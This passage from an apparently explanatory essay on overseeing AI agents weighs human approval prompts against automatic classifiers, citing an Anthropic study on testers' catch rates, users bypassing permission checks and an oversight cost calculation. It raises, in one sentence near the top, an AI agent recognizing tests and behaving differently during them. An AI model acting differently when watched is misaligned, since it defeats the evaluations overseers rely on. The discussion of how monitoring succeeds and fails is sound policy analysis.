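Agents also change more than most police equipment. Chicago revised its list of people so often that RAND's evaluation went out of date, and an update to an agent's model can make an earlier evaluation out of date overnight. A company can rerun a saved set of past tasks after each update, but a model that recognizes the tests may behave differently during them.

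People also behave differently when they are being inspected. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals that patients rated cleaner during inspection periods. Unannounced inspections can help with hospitals, but an AI agent may recognize a test from its content even without warning. Auditors should therefore also examine records of the agent's real work.

### The case against heavy oversight

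The best evidence that too much checking can backfire comes from an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 hired testers. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of those it missed.

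Constant prompts can also lead people to turn off the checks that protect them. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. A company that requires approval for every action could therefore end up with less oversight than one that requires it only for serious risks.

Even careful people can make a system worse. Green describes judges who overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants and detained more people as a result. Oversight also takes money and attention from other work. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which restaurant grading drew inspectors away from more serious food safety hazards.

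Whether checking an AI agent's actions saves money depends on how much a harmful action costs. Suppose a check costs $1 of an employee's time, one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the employee catches 13.6 percent of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did. If a harmful action costs $500, each check prevents about 7 cents of harm on average, so the company loses money. If it costs $1 million, each check prevents about $136 of harm. The company breaks even when a harmful action costs about $7,400 on average.

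This is a strong argument against asking people to approve every routine command. It is weaker as an argument against oversight in general, because the classifier that did better is also a form of oversight. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it work longer without interruption. Its testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

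The calculation also depends on whose losses the company counts. If an agent wrongly closes a customer's account, the company may lose one subscription while the customer loses years of records. A company that counts only its own loss will check too little, as a police department would if it ignored the harm a wrongful arrest does to the person jailed.
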